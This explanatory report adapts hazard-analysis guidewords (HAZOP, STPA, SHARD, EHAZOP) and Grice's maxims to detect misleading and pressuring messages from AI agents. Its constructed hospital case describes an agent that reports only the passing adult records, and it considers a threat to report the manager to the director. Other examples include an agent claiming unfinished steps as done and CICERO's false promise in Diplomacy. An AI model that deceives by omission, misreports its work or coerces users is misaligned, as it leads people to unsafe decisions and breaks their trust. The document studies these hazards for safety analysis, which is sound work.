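# Guidewords for finding misleading and pressuring content in AI-generated messages

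## What guidewords are and why messages are hard to analyse with them

A guideword is a short prompt, such as "no", "more", "late" or "other than". A safety analyst applies it to one feature of a design to imagine how that feature could depart from the designers' intent. Chemical engineers introduced guidewords to find hazards in pipes, pumps and reactors, and analysts have since used them on train protection systems, software and robots.

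A similar list could help people who examine the messages that an AI system sends its users. Here the hazard is a false belief or a decision made under pressure. Nobody appears to have published and validated such a list, so an analyst has to assemble one from HAZOP, the method that introduced guidewords; STPA, a newer method that deals with commands and feedback; and the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of how speakers convey more than they literally say. Each is well established in its own field, but combining them to analyse AI messages is new and untested.

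### How a HAZOP study works

HAZOP is short for "hazard and operability study". Elhosary and Moselhi (2024), in *Automation for HAZOP study*, trace the method to engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain in the mid-1960s. The first paper on it came out in 1974, the same year an explosion at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, England, killed twenty-eight workers. An international standard followed in 2001. The current edition is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

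A HAZOP team consists of specialists from several disciplines, led by a trained study leader. The team first divides the system into parts small enough to state exactly what each one is meant to do. A part may be a length of pipe, a step in a procedure or a signal in a control system. The IEC standard also lists the clauses of a contract, so it already allows for parts made of words.

For each part, the team writes down the design intent, which is the behaviour the designer wants or has specified. They describe it using parameters, such as flow, temperature and pressure in a chemical plant. (The IEC now calls parameters "properties" and spells "guide word" as two words.) They then combine a guideword with a parameter to identify a possible deviation, which the IEC defined in 2001 as a departure from the design intent.

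The table below lists the standard guidewords with their meanings, and its last column applies them to an invented pipe. The pipe's design intent is to carry coolant, a mixture of water and antifreeze, from a tank to a reactor at 50 litres a minute. The flow should start at nine o'clock, once the stirrer is running and before the operator adds a reagent.

| Guideword | Meaning | Deviation in the coolant pipe |
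|---|---|---|
| NO or NOT | Complete negation of the intent | No coolant flows |
| MORE | Quantitative increase | Coolant flows at 80 litres a minute |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | Coolant flows at 20 litres a minute |
| AS WELL AS | Qualitative modification or increase | Coolant arrives with rust in it |
| PART OF | Qualitative modification or decrease | Water arrives without antifreeze |
| REVERSE | Logical opposite of the intent | Liquid runs from the reactor back to the tank |
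| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | Solvent arrives in place of coolant |
| EARLY | Too soon by the clock | Flow starts at half past eight |
| LATE | Too late by the clock | Flow starts at half past nine |
| BEFORE | Too soon in the sequence | Flow starts before the stirrer does |
| AFTER | Too late in the sequence | Flow starts after the operator adds the reagent |

Suppose the team has reached the pair REVERSE and flow. They first ask what could make liquid run backwards, and someone suggests that the pump might stop while the pressure in the reactor stays high. They then identify the consequence, that reactor liquid contaminates the coolant tank. Next they look for safeguards, which Elhosary and Moselhi describe as measures that prevent, detect, control or mitigate the hazardous situation. A non-return valve in the pipe would be one. If the safeguards look too weak, the team recommends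 a change, records it, and goes on to the next pair.

The pairs form a grid, with guidewords along one side and parameters along the other. Some cells stay empty because the combination makes no sense. A team can work through the grid one parameter at a time or one guideword at a time, and in principle the results should be the same. The team can also add its own guidewords as long as it chooses them before the examination starts, so a list made for messages is a legitimate use of the method.

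Added guidewords are not necessarily good ones, however. According to the IEC, a study is comprehensive only if its parameters cover every aspect of the design intent and its guidewords cover every possible deviation. An experienced team can come reasonably close to meeting both conditions for a pipe. For new domains, Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, points out that there is no systematic method for adapting guidewords, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever adapts them. He adds that the choice of parameters matters a great deal because the whole study depends on it.

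### How STPA looks at commands

In a HAZOP study of a pipe, the team follows a deviation forward to its consequence. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks this reasoning is too narrow for systems full of software and people. In *An STPA Primer* (2013), she argues that HAZOP teams still assume direct causality, in which one event leads straight to the next. She says many modern accidents happen when every component works as specified, because of how the components interact. Her alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a matter of keeping a system under adequate control. Leveson, who invented STPA, also claims that it finds every cause that the older methods find, and more. A guideword list for messages does not depend on that claim, but it can borrow STPA's close attention to commands and the beliefs behind them.

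Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps.

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The people with a stake in the system name the losses they will not accept, and the analysts name the hazards, which are system states that lead to such a loss under worst-case conditions. A loss can be anything of value, from a life to customer satisfaction.
2. Model the control structure. This is a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller sends control actions (commands) to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a process model, which is its set of beliefs about the state of things. In a human controller this is the mental model.
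3. Identify unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in some context.
4. Identify loss scenarios. Analysts ask why the controller might issue an unsafe command, and why a safe command might not take effect.

In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) still teaches the same four steps but adds a more formal procedure for the last one, partly to help newcomers who get stuck there.

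The third step is the one that resembles a HAZOP study, because the analyst takes each control action and tries a fixed set of prompts on it. There are four types of unsafe control action, and Leveson and Thomas illustrate them with the automatic brake of an aircraft:

- The controller does not give the command. The autobrake fails to brake during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it.
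- The controller gives the command, and this causes the hazard. The autobrake brakes during a normal take-off.
- The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order. The autobrake acts too long after touchdown.
- The controller stops the command too soon or applies it too long. The autobrake lets go before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Leveson and Thomas say that there are only four types and that each entry must name its context. Braking is vital on landing but dangerous on take-off, so nobody can judge the brake command without knowing the context. Engineers would not have included a command that was always unsafe. A full entry therefore has five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the hazard it leads to.

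A spacecraft example from *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) shows how a false belief can cause an accident. A lander's legs vibrate as they unfold during descent, and the computer receives a signal that the craft has touched down. The computer's process model now wrongly represents the lander as standing on the ground, so the computer switches off the thrusters and the lander crashes. Switching them off would have been correct if the signal had been true. The accidents at issue in AI messages are of the same kind, with a person in place of the computer and a written message in place of the touchdown signal.

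### A constructed example: the hospital database

The following case is constructed. The hospital, the agent and the figures are all invented.

An AI agent asks a hospital manager to approve a switch to a new appointment database. In 200 test imports of patient records, all 120 imports of adult records passed, but 12 of the 80 imports of children's records failed. The hospital can make the switch on any evening, and waiting takes up one hour of staff time.

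These facts can be worded in very different ways. Overall, 188 of 200 imports (94 per cent) passed, but the pass rate for children's records was 85 per cent, and all 12 failures were among them. The only reason to switch tonight is that hour of staff time.

In STPA terms, the unsafe control action here is the manager approving the switch while some children's records still fail to import. The loss might be that a child misses treatment because an appointment has vanished. The manager would approve the switch because her mental model was wrong, as the lander's was, and what she knows about the tests comes mostly from the agent's message.

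### Why a message is an unusual control action

The agent's request can be classed as either feedback or a control action. Under the criteria in the *STPA Handbook*, control requires authority, and the ability to influence someone is not enough. For example, pilots who declare an emergency oblige air traffic control to respond, but they do not control it. By this criterion, the manager controls the agent, her approval is the command, and the request is feedback. But the *Handbook* also ties control to purposeful decisions in pursuit of a goal. An agent that words its request to obtain an approval is steering the manager, even if she has formal authority over it. According to the *Handbook*, choosing the wrong label seldom does much damage, since analysts meet the same scenarios later when they examine feedback. Treating the message as a control action is useful because the analyst then has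 to ask in what ways sending it could do harm.

Three things set it apart from a brake command.

Messages are hard to analyse partly because they act only by changing what the reader believes, feels or decides. A brake command works on valves and hydraulic pressure, which engineers can measure. The reader's beliefs, feelings and decisions can't be found in the text, so the analyst has to judge what they will be after she has read it. The effect is also not always the one the sender wanted. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that a recipient obeys every command, and a reader may ignore a sound warning or accept a bad argument.

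The content of a message also has no limits, which makes it hard to apply the four types of unsafe control action to the agent's message. "Not given" works well if the agent never mentions the 12 failures, and "too late" works well if it mentions them after the manager has approved. "Stopped too soon or applied too long" applies only to commands that last for some time, which a single message does not, although a string of reminders comes close. Every other fault, including a false figure, a slanted summary, an overconfident forecast and a veiled threat, falls under the one remaining type, "giving it causes the hazard". Leveson and Thomas subdivide this type by asking whether the command is too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. Those questions suit a brake, because braking has an amount and a side, but a paragraph of English has neither.

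The HAZOP guidewords do slightly better. PART OF immediately suggests that the agent might report only the adult records. But MORE and LESS need a quantity, and it is unclear which quantity until somebody names a parameter such as stated confidence or urgency, which takes most of the effort.

An analyst cannot solve this problem by listing the possible messages in advance. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* that engineers can assure a deterministic agent by examining every pairing of a state with an action, but cannot do this for a generative AI agent, where a small change in the input may cause a large change in the output. The paper also describes two faults that matter for messages. An agent with a five-step task may carry out only the first and last steps and report all five as done. An agent that recommends a medical treatment without giving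 its success rate may appear more authoritative than it should. The paper is a short, agenda-setting one that uses these faults as illustrations and does not measure how often they occur. They still show that an agent's reports need examination as much as its actions do.

The last difference is that a message's effect depends on who reads it. The sentence "All 120 adult records passed" does no harm to the engineer who ran the tests, because she already knows about the children's records. It tells the head of a clinic that treats only adults exactly what he needs to know. But the hospital manager, who has seen none of the results, may think that the tests went well and give her approval. An STPA analyst can accommodate this, since every unsafe control action already needs a context. However, instruments can confirm the context of a brake command, such as "during take-off", while the context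 of a message includes what a particular reader already knows, hopes for and fears, which the analyst has to find out or guess.

### How a true sentence can produce a false belief

The sentence about adult records is accurate, but it could still mislead the manager. Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the usual explanation of how this happens. He proposed that conversation rests on a cooperative principle, by which people contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point and expect others to do the same. He set out four groups of maxims under this principle. Speakers should not say what they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for (Quality). They should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (Quantity). They should be relevant (Relation). They should also be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity (Manner).

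Listeners use these expectations to work out what a speaker means beyond the words. Grice called this extra meaning an implicature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* defines as something meant, implied or suggested that is distinct from what is said. In an example from Davies (2000), one person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other replies that he is going to the supermarket in five minutes. Taken literally, the reply is unrelated to the question, but the listener assumes that he is cooperating and looks for a reading that makes his reply relevant. She concludes that the milk has run out and that he will buy some.

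Suppose the hospital manager asks how the tests went, and the agent replies that all 120 adult records passed. She assumes that the agent has told her as much as she needs, because a cooperative colleague would have mentioned it if another group of records had failed. So she infers that there is no bad news. Her inference is false, although the reply is true. The listener in the milk example reasoned the same way but reached a true conclusion.

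Analysts therefore cannot simply turn the maxims into a list of faults. The man with the milk appears to break the maxim of relation, but his listener ends up correctly informed. The hazard is a false belief, and a broken maxim is only a hint of where to look for one. Maxims can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* mentions the speaker who must either say less than the listener wants or say something without sufficient evidence. An agent that does not know why the 12 imports failed is in that position if the manager asks for the reason. The encyclopedia also notes that later theorists have modified Grice's principles and that relevance theorists have replaced them. Which theory is right matters little for finding hazards, since the manager will draw her inference under any of them.

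A more serious gap is that the maxims cover the exchange of information but not the consequences of refusing a request. "If you do not approve tonight, I will tell the director that you held up the project" is a threat, but it may be true, relevant, brief and fully informative, and so satisfy all four groups of maxims. An analyst therefore needs another source of guidewords for pressure.

The hospital case can now separate three faults that everyday speech tends to run together:

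- To lie is to state what one believes to be false so that the listener will believe it, as in "All 200 imports passed."
- To mislead is to bring the listener to a false belief, which a speaker can do with nothing but true words, as in "All 120 adult records passed" and silence about the rest.
- To pressure is to make refusal or delay costly or unpleasant in a way that gives no good reason to agree, as in the threat to tell the director.

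The definition of lying refers to what the speaker believes, and philosophers may doubt that an AI agent believes anything. A hazard analyst does not have to settle this because, as Leveson and Thomas stress, a hazard in STPA is an unsafe state of the system, whatever caused it. If the manager wrongly thinks that the children's records are safe, the hospital is in danger whether the agent meant to deceive her, copied a wrong figure or wrote a careless summary.

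## Guideword lists already used on information and conversation

Safety engineers were applying guidewords to information long before they had chatbots to examine. Their lists cover signals between computers, speech between operators, stored data and the behaviour of robots. An analyst can take words for AI messages from any of these lists, but they were designed for other hazards, so it helps to know what each one leaves out.

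### SHARD and the categories of communication error

The closest starting point is probably SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a variant of HAZOP that David Pumfrey set out in a doctoral thesis at the University of York in 1999. Where a HAZOP team follows liquid through a plant, SHARD analysts follow information through a system. They draw a diagram of the data that passes between its parts and try five guidewords on each flow. Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, another York thesis, explains them with examples from conversation:

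- OMISSION: information does not arrive when it should. The agent fails to ask a required question.
- COMMISSION: information arrives when it should not. The agent gives an unnecessary or out-of-context response.
- EARLY and LATE: information arrives too soon or too late, by the clock or relative to other events.
- VALUE: information arrives on time, but its content is wrong. The agent misunderstands a symptom and records the wrong one.

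Four of the five words concern whether and when information arrives, so VALUE has to cover everything about its content. Pumfrey divided value errors into coarse ones, which the receiver can detect, and subtle ones, which it cannot. If the agent in the hospital case reported that 212 of 200 test imports had passed, the manager would see that something was wrong. "All 200 imports passed" is a subtle error, because nothing in the sentence shows that it is false. Engineers care about the difference because a receiver can reject a coarse error without help, while a subtle one needs an independent check.

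The split does not separate false statements from misleading truths. The manager cannot detect anything wrong with the true sentence "All 120 adult records passed" either, so it counts as a subtle error along with the false one. But the two need different safeguards, because a checker who compared each sentence with the test log would catch only the false one.

The true sentence may not even be a value error. If the analyst treats the whole test report as one flow, the error is VALUE, because the report arrived with defective content, but if the children's results are a separate flow, it is OMISSION, because they never arrived. For software, analysts can answer such questions from a data-flow diagram, because the designers have already decided what passes between the components. A paragraph of English has no such diagram, so the analyst has to decide how finely to divide it.

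Methods for predicting human error have slightly more terms for problems with content. SHERPA, which David Embrey published in 1986, has three categories of communication error: information not communicated, wrong information communicated, and information communication incomplete. TRACEr, which Steven Shorrock and Barry Kirwan developed for air traffic control, has similar categories and adds unclear information. "Incomplete" fits the sentence about adult records better than any SHARD guideword does, and "unclear" would fit a report in which the manager could not tell which records had failed.

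These categories suit an operator who tries to pass on information but makes a mistake, such as a controller who leaves the altitude out of a clearance. In that setting, everyone knows what a complete message contains. An agent's report to a manager has no such standard form, and every summary is incomplete in that it leaves out most of what the sender knows. Neither method has a communication category for a message that passes on everything correctly but adds a threat.

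### Properties that data can lose

*Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network of engineers, researchers and regulators, lists 24 properties that data may need for a system to operate safely. The hazard is typically the loss of one of these properties, so an analyst can turn each into a prompt by asking what would happen if the message lost it. What counts as a loss depends on the intended use, since data that is recent enough for one purpose may be too old for another. The 2026 edition is version 4.0, and the previous edition (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2025) also has an appendix of HAZOP guidewords.

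Many of the properties, such as lifetime and disposability, matter mainly to people who store data, but others work well for messages. The last column below applies eight of these to the hospital case.

| Property | What it requires | A message that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The data is correct and unaltered | "All 200 imports passed" |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | The adult results without the children's |
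| Accuracy | There is enough detail for the intended use | "94 per cent of imports passed" |
| Timeliness | The data is as recent as necessary | Results from before the latest change to the software |
| Traceability | A reader can follow the data back to its source | Pass rates with no reference to the test log |
| Priority | The data comes in the required order | The hour of staff time first, the 12 failures last |
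| Goldilocks | There is neither too much data nor too little | All 200 results, one per line, with no summary |
| Clarity | The data is visible and nothing obscures it | The 12 failures in an attachment that the message does not mention |

This clearly improves on VALUE because the false total, the missing group, the uninformative average and the hidden attachment now have separate names, and each name suggests a different repair. The Club describes four of the properties as recent additions, including Goldilocks and clarity, which are particularly useful for messages.

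The Safety-Critical Systems Club also distinguishes hazards in the data from hazards in how a system uses it. On an electronic sea chart, for example, the stored data may be entirely correct, but zooming out removes small features from the screen just when the crew need to know about them. The 94 per cent figure hides the children's records in the same way. The club therefore asks engineers to consider missing data ("dark data") and obscured data ("dazzle data") as well as wrong data.

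All these properties describe the data, though, and none covers what a reader believes. Explainability comes closest, because it requires that someone can explain the data to the people who need to understand it. But an analyst could check a message against all 24 properties without asking what the manager would conclude from it. The guidance mentions that misinformation can cause indirect harm but focuses on physical harm.

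None of the 24 properties covers pressure. Timeliness is about the age of the data, so an invented deadline doesn't violate it, although the deadline would violate integrity because it is false. The threat to tell the director is harder to detect because it can have all 24 properties, just as it can satisfy all of Grice's maxims.

### EHAZOP and the user's expectations

EHAZOP, or "ethical HAZOP", is relevant here because a threat is an ethical problem as much as an informational one. It was developed for assistive robots, which help people with chronic conditions to live at home. Many of its hazards come from the British standard BS 8611, whose list includes deception, loss of privacy and addiction to robots. The website Stories and Computing recommends EHAZOP for robots that deal with the public and says it can also be applied to an AI without a body. It gives ten guidewords, and the table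 shows them applied to the hospital agent.

| Guideword | Meaning | Possible deviation in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| MORE | Some feature or function is increased or emphasised | The agent argues for the switch when it should only report |
| LESS | Some feature or function is decreased or played down | The agent mentions the failures only in passing |
| NOT ENOUGH | Provision is inadequate | The agent reports no results for children's records |
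| TOO MUCH | Provision or emphasis is excessive | The agent sends a reminder every ten minutes |
| EARLY | The function comes sooner than expected | The agent asks for approval before the tests end |
| LATE | The function comes later than expected | The agent reports the failures after approval |
| NEVER | An expected function does not happen | The agent never reports the tests |
| AS WELL AS | The function has a side effect that the user does not perceive | A status report also steers the manager towards approval |
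| REVERSE | The function has the opposite effect from the one expected | A report meant to inform leaves a false belief |
| DIFFERENT | The same wording as for MORE, apparently by mistake | None that MORE does not cover |

AS WELL AS is the most interesting of these because it covers influence that the user does not notice. This is close to what people usually mean by manipulation, and none of the lists for data or human error has a word for it. TOO MUCH covers the nagging. But REVERSE applies equally to "All 200 imports passed" and "All 120 adult records passed", because both give the manager the opposite of the information she needed. No guideword clearly fits the threat either. An analyst could file it under MORE, as excessive persuasion, but would have to think of the threat first.

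*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and a first trial. This version uses seven guidewords (MORE, LESS, EARLY, LATE, OPPOSITE, IN ADDITION and NEVER), and an analyst who adopts EHAZOP has to say which version they are using. It defines each guideword relative to what the user expects, whereas a conventional HAZOP team would start from what the designer intends. This has some appeal for messages, because the manager's false inference depends on what she expects of the agent. The drawback is that expectations can be low. If a manager assumes that every supplier exaggerates, an exaggerated report will match her expectations and the guidewords will show no deviation.

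The trial concerned Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen. The participants considered three functions: reminding a user to take medication, offering a video call when the user seems lonely, and suggesting exercises after a long period without movement. They asked "what if" questions, such as what would happen if the robot had less autonomy than the user expected. Time ran short, so their results cover only two of the functions and the robot's physical design. They recorded 21 hazards, counting the same type of hazard again when it arose in a different setting. Two of the hazards were of types that BS 8611 does not fully consider.

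Several of the hazards were labelled deception. A user might believe that Ari was monitoring her when it was not, assume that its cameras were behind its eyes, or expect its arms to lift more than they could. These false beliefs are all about the robot itself. Nobody recorded the robot telling the user something false or misleading about the world, which is the hazard in the hospital.

The trial came closer to covering pressure. Under MORE, participants imagined one user who could no longer concentrate because Ari kept interrupting, another who came to see Ari as an authority figure, and a third who began to doubt her own feelings because Ari kept telling her that she was lonely. They named this last hazard "erosion of confidence", one of the two new types. The word MORE does not refer to confidence, authority or interruption, so the participants had to supply those ideas in discussion. Menon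 and colleagues recommend a free-flowing discussion over finishing each guideword in turn.

There is still little evidence for the method. The only participants were the paper's five authors. They all thought well of EHAZOP afterwards, but acknowledge that taking part themselves may have biased the results. The trial also used a humanoid robot, so it cannot confirm that the method works on an AI that interacts only through messages.

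### An agent that calculates insulin doses

Aftab tried guidewords on agents whose main job is conversation. One was a text-based prototype for women with gestational diabetes, which is diabetes that begins in pregnancy. It asks for the patient's weight and trimester, then calculates her total daily insulin dose by multiplying her weight in kilograms by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 for the first, second or third trimester. A machine-learning component interprets what she writes, fixed rules calculate the dose, and the agent replies using a ready-made template.

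Aftab analyzed this agent with HAZOP-UML, the method from Guiochet's paper on human-robot interaction. The analyst draws the conversation as a sequence diagram in UML, a standard notation for software design, and applies guidewords to each message in turn. Aftab considered STPA but thought it less suitable where people and computers interact in complex ways. That reason is debatable, since STPA includes the mental models of human controllers, but a diagram of the dialogue gives the analyst a definite series of messages to examine. The thesis presents six deviations.

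| Message | Guideword | Deviation | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient gives weight | LESS | The agent reads 7 instead of 70 | Major |
| Patient gives weight | AS WELL AS | She adds a symptom such as "tired", and the agent takes it for a new request | Major |
| Patient gives weight | OTHER THAN | She gives pounds, and the agent assumes kilograms | Catastrophic |
| Patient gives trimester | MORE | The agent records the wrong trimester | Major |
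| Agent gives dose | NO | The agent gives no dose | Major |
| Agent gives dose | LESS | The agent gives the wrong dose | Major |

The confusion of units is the best example of what the method can find. A woman who weighs 70 kilograms and is in her third trimester should get 63 units a day. If she types 154, her weight in pounds, the agent will calculate about 139 units, more than twice the correct dose. The arithmetic is correct, but the agent's belief about her weight is wrong, as in the lander example. Aftab thinks a less formal analysis might have missed this deviation, which is plausible, although nobody ran one for comparison.

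Aftab merges the six deviations into two hazards, an incorrect dose and no dose. Four of the six deviations concern how the agent understands the patient, and only two concern what the patient then reads. Some deviations also omit the direction of the error that the guideword specifies. MORE applied to the trimester becomes "wrong trimester", and LESS applied to the dose becomes "wrong dose", although an underdose and an overdose harm a patient in different ways.

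One of the proposed safeguards can itself produce a misleading truth. Aftab requires the agent to repeat the weight and trimester to the patient and wait for her to confirm them. Suppose the agent writes, "You gave your weight as 154. Is that right?" The question is accurate, and she will say yes, but she will also wrongly conclude that the agent has understood her weight. A separate requirement that the agent ask for the weight in kilograms makes this less likely, but none of the six rows would have led an analyst to inspect the confirmation message.

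Confidence is another parameter that the six rows leave out. Aftab found by experiment that it matters. A classifier trained to recognise 25 medical symptoms was right on 99.4 per cent of 1,000 new descriptions. Aftab then gave it 1,000 requests unrelated to medicine. Because it could answer only with a symptom, it classed a question about a microwave's warranty, for example, as a skin complaint. The classifier's measured uncertainty was about twenty times higher on average for these requests, so a monitor could use that measure to hold back doubtful answers. The insulin agent had no such monitor, and Aftab concedes that a confidently wrong but plausible reading could still get through. Even if the agent had one, the analyst would have to ask separately how much confidence the agent expresses to the patient.

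### An agent that telephones cataract patients

The thesis's main case is an agent already in use at several NHS trusts, the organisations that run Britain's public hospitals. Aftab gives it the pseudonym Hinata. It telephones patients after cataract surgery, confirms who they are, and asks about five symptoms: marked redness of the eye, severe pain, disturbed vision, new floaters and flashing lights. It then decides whether the patient should return to hospital for a review. A clinical supervisor can examine the call on a dashboard and override the agent's decision.

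Aftab used SHARD here because the agent's main job is to carry information between patient and hospital. The eight rows selected for the thesis's main text show what the analysis looks like. A "slot" is the place in the agent's records for one item of information, such as whether the patient has pain, and an "intent" is the meaning the agent assigns to what the patient said.

| Flow | Guideword | Deviation | Effect |
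|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | OMISSION | Empty slot | Incomplete automatic decision |
| Next action | VALUE | Incorrect slot | Incorrect automatic decision |
| Intent classification | VALUE | Incorrect intent | Incorrect safety-check decision |
| Training data for the language component | VALUE | Incorrect data | Incorrect safety-check decision |
| Conversation input | LATE | Delayed input | Delayed referral |
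| Supervisor's input | OMISSION | No input | Incomplete decision |
| Supervisor's input | EARLY | Input too early | Incorrect decision |
| Supervisor's input | VALUE | Incorrect input | Incorrect decision |

The appendix has tables for fourteen flows, and Aftab withholds others for confidentiality. The tables contain 35 deviations, excluding entries marked "not applicable". Seventeen are value errors, twelve are omissions, four are late, two are early, and none fall under COMMISSION.

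The table for response generation, the step in which the agent decides what to tell the patient, bears most directly on misleading messages. OMISSION yields "no response generated" and LATE yields a delayed response. Aftab marks COMMISSION and EARLY as not applicable. VALUE yields "incorrect response generated", with possible causes in the software, the dialogue rules and the language component. Aftab recommends tracing a faulty response back through every component that fed it, which would help a programmer find the fault, but the table does not list the kinds of incorrect response to look for.

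A neighbouring table on the agent's response templates is a little more specific. It has one value error for incorrect text and another for unnatural text, which covers ambiguous wording that the patient may not understand. Aftab therefore requires responses to be grammatical and clinically unambiguous. This is sensible, but "All 120 adult records passed" would satisfy the requirement.

The row most like the hospital case concerns the supervisor's dashboard, which may display the patient's words incorrectly. In both cases, a person makes the decision using facts supplied by a machine. Aftab calls this error critical because the supervisor acts on what the dashboard shows. The recommendation is for the dashboard to show an accurate transcript. An accurate transcript of only half the call could mislead the supervisor just as badly, but VALUE does not prompt anyone to consider that possibility.

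From the full set of deviations Aftab draws four failure modes:

- The agent assigns the wrong intent to a patient's description of symptoms.
- The agent records a critical symptom wrongly or not at all.
- The supervisor enters an invalid or premature judgement that overrides the agent's.
- The supervisor delays a patient's referral.

Two are failures of the agent to understand, and two are human errors. None is a failure in what the agent tells anyone. The four hazards that follow are under-referral, over-referral, late referral and misidentification of the patient. In workshops, developers and clinicians judged the worst plausible outcome of under-referral to be a missed complication, such as a detached retina, with permanent loss of vision. They rated the severity as major but the likelihood as low, because the agent confirms symptoms with the patient and people review uncertain calls.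 They rated over-referral as minor and also unlikely.

Aftab calculates scores by multiplying severity by likelihood, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 for under-referral and 2 × 2 = 4 for over-referral. The NHS matrix printed in the thesis instead uses scores from 1 to 5, and assigns 3 to the first combination and 1 to the second. Aftab classes under-referral as undesirable and over-referral as acceptable, which matches the matrix's descriptions of 3 and 1. But a reader who looked up over-referral's published score of 4 in the matrix would find that it means action is mandatory. Late referral and misidentification have the same ratings as under-referral, but the thesis gives neither a score.

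To evaluate the work, Aftab interviewed one technical and two clinical members of staff, in two sessions of about 40 and 30 minutes. They found the hazards realistic, and the medical director added only that the right people should get to the right place. All three already knew the system or its clinical pathway, so their agreement shows that the list makes sense to insiders but is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Aftab analysed the interviews alone and lists the small sample and the absence of patients among the thesis's limitations. The absence of patients matters particularly for misleading or pressuring messages, because patients are the ones who hear them.

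### What a script keeps out

These gaps had limited consequences for the two agents because both use scripted responses. Developers wrote the templates in advance, so they can read every one and correct any that might mislead. The scripts may also explain why COMMISSION had no use in response generation, since an agent that speaks only when a rule selects a template has little opportunity to volunteer a reassurance, an opinion or a threat. An agent built on a large language model composes its own sentences and can volunteer all three. COMMISSION does not distinguish between them, just as VALUE does not distinguish between kinds of wrong content.

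Aftab names such agents as the next subject for research and expects them to have the same broad categories of failure, though with different causes. Aftab proposes studying hallucination, in which a model invents plausible but false medical information, and inputs that manipulate the model. The thesis also includes a suggestion to apply SHARD or HAZOP to systems that look up documents before they answer. Each would address a real danger, but the hospital agent could retrieve the correct test log, copy the figures accurately, and still mislead the manager by telling her only about the adults.

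## Stating what a message should convey, and to whom

An analyst can call that report a deviation only after stating what the manager should have learned from it. A HAZOP team compares a pipe with its design intent, but the messages an AI agent composes don't come with one, so the analyst has to write it. This "intended message" is a statement of what the reader should believe, and be free to decide, after reading. Many wordings could satisfy it, so it is not a model text.

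### Writing an intended message

Nobody appears to have published a procedure for this. In the hospital case, the analyst could write down four things:

- **The decision:** whether to switch to the new appointment database tonight.
- **The reader:** the hospital manager, who has the authority to approve the switch but has seen none of the test results.
- **The beliefs that the evidence warrants:** All 120 imports of adults' records passed, but 12 of the 80 imports of children's records failed. The cause is unknown, so a switch tonight could lose children's appointments. Waiting takes up one hour of staff time.
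- **The choices that must stay open:** She can approve the switch tonight, put it off to any other evening, ask for more tests or refuse. Waiting costs her nothing except the hour.

The analyst should take these facts from the test log before reading the agent's message. Someone who first reads that 94 per cent of imports passed may see the tests as a success with a minor problem, and write the intended message to match.

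A message should be judged against the evidence, because the sender's aims cannot serve as the standard. If a supplier built the agent to win approvals, approval is its design intent, and "All 120 adult records passed" serves that intent perfectly. The evidence is also a steadier standard than the user's expectations, which EHAZOP uses.

The nearest published equivalent is Microsoft's *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to audit conversational AI systems and uses deception as its test case. The method first fixes a "reference basis", the set of facts, documents and tool outputs that auditors will treat as true. A system misrepresents something if it contradicts this basis or presents a claim as more certain, better verified or better sourced than the basis supports.

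Two of their rules are useful here. First, a remark in the conversation does not normally count as evidence about the world, so the manager's assumption that the tests went well does not show that they did. Second, an error matters only if correcting it would plausibly change what the user understands, relies on or decides. Reporting 121 adult records instead of 120 would pass under this rule, but leaving out the 12 failures would not.

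A reference basis contains only facts, so the analyst still has to add who the reader is and what choices she has. The basis may also be too narrow. Fogliato and colleagues judge a system by the information available to it at that point in the conversation, which is a fair way to judge a system. But if a technician found another fault and told nobody, the manager needs to know about that too, so it belongs in the intended message.

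It helps to list the warranted beliefs separately, because a single accuracy score would hide which things the reader is wrong about. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure called belief misalignment, which divides the state of the world into features and compares the listener's belief about each one with the truth. After reading "All 120 adult records passed", the manager would be right about the adults' records and wrong about the children's.

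### Intention or effect

The intended message does not describe the agent's motives, though many philosophers think deception depends on them. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), the standard view is that deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief, so a speaker who misleads by accident does not deceive.

Some AI researchers take the same approach. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that deception requires an intent both to mislead and to achieve some objective, and defends this with a thought experiment in which a program flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the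 time, it will trade and not admit it. This looks like deceit, but the program kept quiet because of a coin flip, not because of how its silence would affect the user.

Other researchers start from the effect. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and does not require the system to have beliefs or goals. One example is CICERO, which Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. The false promise was part of a pattern that helped CICERO win, and an observer can see this without deciding whether the program believes anything. *Trilemma* (2026) similarly requires only that an agent cause the false belief in a goal-directed way, so framing and omission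 can count as deception.

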